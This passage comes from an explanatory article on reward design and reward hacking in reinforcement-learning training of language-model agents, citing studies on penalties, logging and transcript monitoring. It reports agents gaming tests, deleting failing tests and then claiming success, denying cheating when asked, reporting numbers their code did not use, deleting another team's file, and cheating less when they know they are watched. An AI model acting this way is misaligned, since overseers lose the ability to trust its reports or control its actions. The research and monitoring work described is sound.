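Chen, Hong and colleagues used PPO. With GRPO instead, an automatically adjusted weight would cancel in the same groups as a fixed one, so the constraint would have no effect in those groups. If no policy can meet the limit, the algorithm will raise the weight indefinitely.

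### Choosing among candidate rewards

Another approach is to write many rewards and choose between them by task results. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated robots that run, balance or manipulate objects. GPT-4 writes a set of candidate rewards as code, and each candidate gets its own policy. The algorithm repeatedly chooses one candidate, trains its policy for a while and measures that policy on the task reward. Promising candidates get more training time, but the others still get some, because a reward that looks best early on may stop helping later.

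With the same budget, ORSO's policies performed 56 percent better on average than those from an earlier method that trains with every candidate reward for the same amount of time. ORSO also used up to eight times less computing while matching the performance of rewards written by experts. The same procedure could choose between sets of weights.

ORSO protects against one kind of reward hacking, since a policy that collects the added terms but neglects the task will score badly and lose its training time. It gives no protection if the task reward itself is faulty. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that one candidate always yields at least as much total task reward as any other. If none of the candidates is good, the algorithm has to generate new ones. It also has to train several policies at once, which takes little compute for simulated robots but much more for large language models.

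### Penalties that reduced hacking

An added penalty can close a loophole in the success reward. This is a reason not to reward success alone, even though added terms cause many of these problems.

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, worked with models that answer multiple-choice medical questions and are supposed to explain their reasoning first. Such models sometimes put the answer where the reasoning should be, or write their reasoning outside the section meant for it. The reward is

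R = 1.0A − 0.5P − 0.3Q

A is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. P measures how closely the reasoning resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", and counts only when the resemblance exceeds a threshold. Q is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

They trained two 3B models on 1,000 questions and tested each on 200 similar questions and 200 from another source. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers that broke the rules.

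| Model and questions | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, similar | 34% / 23% | 40% / 5% |
| Qwen2.5, other source | 19% / 45% | 19% / 20% |
| Llama 3.2, similar | 41% / 11% | 42% / 6% |
| Llama 3.2, other source | 20% / 32% | 15% / 36% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen. Llama improved on similar questions, but both measures got worse on questions from the other source. With samples this small, the differences for Llama could be due to chance. The detector that counted violations used the same kinds of rule as the penalties, so a model that learned to avoid the listed phrases without reasoning any better would appear to have improved.

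In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a simpler loophole in a model that names the emotions in a video. The score ignored synonyms and gave credit for matching the reference answer. Longer lists had more chances to match, so the model listed many words. Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the score by a factor that shrinks when the list is longer than the reference. In the table, n is the number of words in the model's list and m is the number in the reference. The table shows the factor for n = 8 and m = 2, along with the final benchmark score.

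| Factor when n is greater than m | Two words in the reference, eight listed | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| log m / log n | 0.33 | 68.05 |
| m / n | 0.25 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.14 | 67.60 |

All three factors stopped the overlong lists and lowered the score by less than a point. Part of that drop may not be a real loss, because the longer lists had benefited from the same loophole in the benchmark. The factor in the last row also caused the reward to deteriorate during training, so Lian and colleagues recommend the other two. However, the logarithmic factor, otherwise the mildest, becomes the harshest when the reference contains a single word, because log m is then zero and any longer list earns nothing.

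Lian and colleagues also tested five rewards in various combinations. Adding a format reward to the accuracy reward improved the results, but using all five together made them worse. They blame interference between the rewards. However, three of the five reduced performance when used alone, so the full set may have done badly just because it included them.

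## How to watch the terms during training

Lian and colleagues noticed that their model was listing too many words, so they added a penalty for overlong lists. The reward curve alone would not have shown the problem, since longer lists earned more. A hack by definition keeps the total reward high, so a designer who wants to catch one during training has to measure something else as well.

### Rewards that recovered while the reasoning disappeared

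Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two research ideas and predict which would do better on a given benchmark. They wanted the model to reason before it answered. It earned 3 points for a correct prediction and lost 3 for a wrong one. It also had to put its reasoning in a marked section and label its answer, gaining half a point for each requirement it met and losing half a point for each it missed. The content of the reasoning section had no direct effect on the reward.

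After roughly 23,000 training steps, the outputs suddenly grew much longer and the reward plunged, perhaps because many outputs hit the 3,600-token limit before reaching an answer. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens and stayed there, which left room for the required markers and the answer but not for reasoning. The reward returned to about its earlier level, so on a plot of the reward alone, this would look like a brief instability followed by a recovery.

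Testing the model's accuracy might not have exposed the change either. The model trained without example explanations got 72.7 percent of the test pairs right, while a version that first learned from such examples and kept writing coherent explanations got 71.4 percent. The loss was in the explanations, so detecting it required measuring them.

Meta had a similar experience with models that decide whether online content breaks its rules. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for giving the correct label, and its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Many ended up as little more than "true" or "false". The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but mainly because shorter explanations make fewer statements that could be wrong. If an explanation goes from ten statements with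 two errors to two statements with one error, the number of errors halves while the share of false statements rises from 20 to 50 percent. A quality measure therefore needs to account for length.

### What to log

The failures in the earlier cases would have shown up in at least one of the following quantities.

| Quantity | A problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each term separately, before weighting | Novelty rises while success falls |
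| Each term's share of the spread within groups | A tiny bonus determines the advantages |
| Fraction of groups in which every attempt fails, and in which every attempt succeeds | The weight on a secondary term cancels |
| Rates of behaviour, such as edits, questions, tool calls and output length | The agent avoids the work |
| Success on held-out tasks that play no part in the reward | The reward rises but the agent gets no better |

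The second quantity is the least familiar. One way to calculate a term's share is

share = Cov(T, R) / Var(R)

Here T is the weighted term, R is the total reward, Var(R) is the variance of the reward within the group, and Cov(T, R) measures how much the term and the reward vary together. The terms' shares add up to 100 percent, although a single share can be negative.

In the earlier example of a prediction bonus, the four attempts have weighted bonuses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. If all four fail, the bonus accounts for 100 percent of the spread in total reward. If the first attempt succeeds and earns 10 points, the bonus's share is about −0.4 percent, which is negative because the successful attempt has the smallest bonus. The average bonus is 0.05 in both cases, so someone who logs only the average can't tell whether the bonus is harmless or controls training.

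Wang logged only averages. The software computes the bonus and the penalty for invalid actions separately, so logging their shares would have been easy. The shares must be calculated over the same samples as the normalisation, which for Wang means all the steps in a group.

The fraction of all-fail groups is simpler to log than the shares. In Wang's run with groups of eight, it started at about 50 to 60 percent and climbed to 100. In a run with groups of 16, it reached 100 percent around step 75, about five steps before the first check without a success. That left little warning, so the climb is more useful to watch. The fraction doesn't help in WebShop, which gives partial credit, so a designer would need the shares there.

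Some training software discards uninformative groups or invalid attempts before the update, and the designer should log how much it discards and why. When Wang left all-fail groups out of training, this removed 23 to 77 percent of the samples at each step. Cursor's discarded tool calls are a more serious example, because the number discarded would have risen as Composer learned to make broken calls.

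Behaviour rates can reveal a hack that the reward can't penalise. For example, Composer's excessive questions showed up as missing edits in Cursor's chart of its editing rate. A useful rate is one that the hack has to change, such as the number of tool calls per question for the image model that stopped using its tools. Improvements are worth checking too, because Wang's collapsed agent made far fewer invalid actions than the healthy one.

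Held-out success is the most direct check, but small tests are noisy. One of Wang's runs averaged 49.5 percent over its last six checks of 32 games each, then scored 38.6 percent on the larger test of 140 games. Another went from 32.8 to 45.0 percent. If the true success rate is near 50 percent, a designer needs about 625 independent attempts to reduce the standard error to two percentage points. The held-out tasks also need a scoring program without the flaws of the one used in training. A designer who uses the results to adjust the reward, as CARE does, needs a second held-out set for an independent check.

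### A rule that gave early warning

Wang also tested whether such measurements can predict a collapse. The rule raises an alarm once a run has met three conditions, though not necessarily at the same time:

- The model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, has declined.
- At least 95 percent of its predictions are correct.
- Its attempts last at least 95 percent of the maximum length, or 47.5 of the 50 steps in ALFWorld.

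An agent that meets all three conditions has probably settled into a predictable routine and is running out of time instead of finishing its tasks. Watching entropy alone would have caused false alarms, because a model also becomes more certain as it masters a task. In one healthy run, entropy fell to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28 to 59 percent.

Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and then applied the rule once to 14 others. Three of these had collapsed, and the rule flagged them 73, 53 and 13 steps before they did. It also flagged one of the 11 runs that had not collapsed. The agent in that run, which earned a bonus for reporting confidence, finished at 38.6 percent on the larger test, below the 44.1 percent average of the runs without a bonus, so the flag may have been partly justified.

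This is a good record on a very small sample. A rule that detects only 37 percent of collapses would catch three out of three about 5 percent of the time. A rule that wrongly flags 36 percent of healthy runs would flag at most one in 11 about 5 percent of the time. Wang had used two of the healthy runs in deciding to require all three conditions, which leaves nine independent healthy runs. Wang never scored the rule on several runs that collapsed later, including both in WebShop.

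The warning times also overstate how early the warnings come, because they are measured back from the collapse itself, which Wang defines as the start of a lasting period with success at or below 6.5 percent. Success begins to decline well before that. In the original 4B run, about 40 steps separated the start of the decline from the first check without a success, so a 13-step warning may well come after the decline has begun. The remedies that worked in Wang's experiments were all in place before the decline. In the runs used to set the thresholds, the warning signs did appear 15 to 30 steps before the decline. Wang did not report trying the obvious response to an alarm, which would be to stop the run and restart from an earlier checkpoint.

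The rule also covers only one kind of failure. It misses the 8B agents that collapsed while training on predictions directly, because their attempts did not run to the maximum length. A rule for Mule and colleagues' model would have to test for shrinking outputs instead. The thresholds may carry over less well than the general idea, which is to look for a secondary term near its maximum together with behaviour that suggests the agent has stopped doing the task.

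### Reading what the agent did

Reading an agent's transcript, the record of its reasoning, actions and results, can expose a hack that the metrics miss because nobody thought to measure it.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two ways that METR, which evaluates AI models, looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 model. On research tasks with open-ended scores, METR inspected unusually high-scoring runs. Where it found cheating, it read every run on that type of task and found many more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed to produce a high score. Other tasks had a maximum score of 1, so high scores were not suspicious, and METR had another model read the transcripts. Both methods produced many false positives, so a person still has to check the runs they flag.

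Language models that review an agent's work are fairly good at detecting obvious cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the tests or writing the expected answers into the program. They compared human review with hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model judge. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. The audit of GPU kernels that had passed hidden tests also found further hacks.

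Occasional spot checks can miss rare behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of them. One agent deleted a failing test and then reported that it had converted the tests successfully, although its reasoning mentioned the deletion. At that rate, a random sample of 50 transcripts has a 64 percent chance of including at least one such case, and a sample of about 150 has a 95 percent chance.

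Checking an agent's work is more reliable than asking the agent about it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes nearly dismissing correct alarms about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 because the model's explanations sounded honest. The model's code used different numbers from the ones it had reported.

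If a warning signal becomes part of the reward, the agent can exploit it like any other term. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, caution that penalising detected hacks can teach a model to hack undetectably. For example, output length was a good warning sign for Mule and colleagues until they penalised responses of fewer than 600 characters. The model then repeated three or four sentences before giving its answer.

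### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, news reports said that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat much less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

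Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

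The table combines figures from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same benchmark. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
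| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These are rates for finished models in test scenarios. They don't show how often the models found hacks during training, or whether better rewards, better monitoring or something else explains the low rates.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, but the two tie in Gray Swan's results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round after learning that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK institute AISI, reports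 cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

A model may also behave better when it knows someone is measuring its behaviour. In one scenario designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single scenario, and it doesn't establish that Gray Swan's figures are too low. But a developer testing whether a new reward has increased cheating would do well to run the same scenarios before and after training, with and without such a line.
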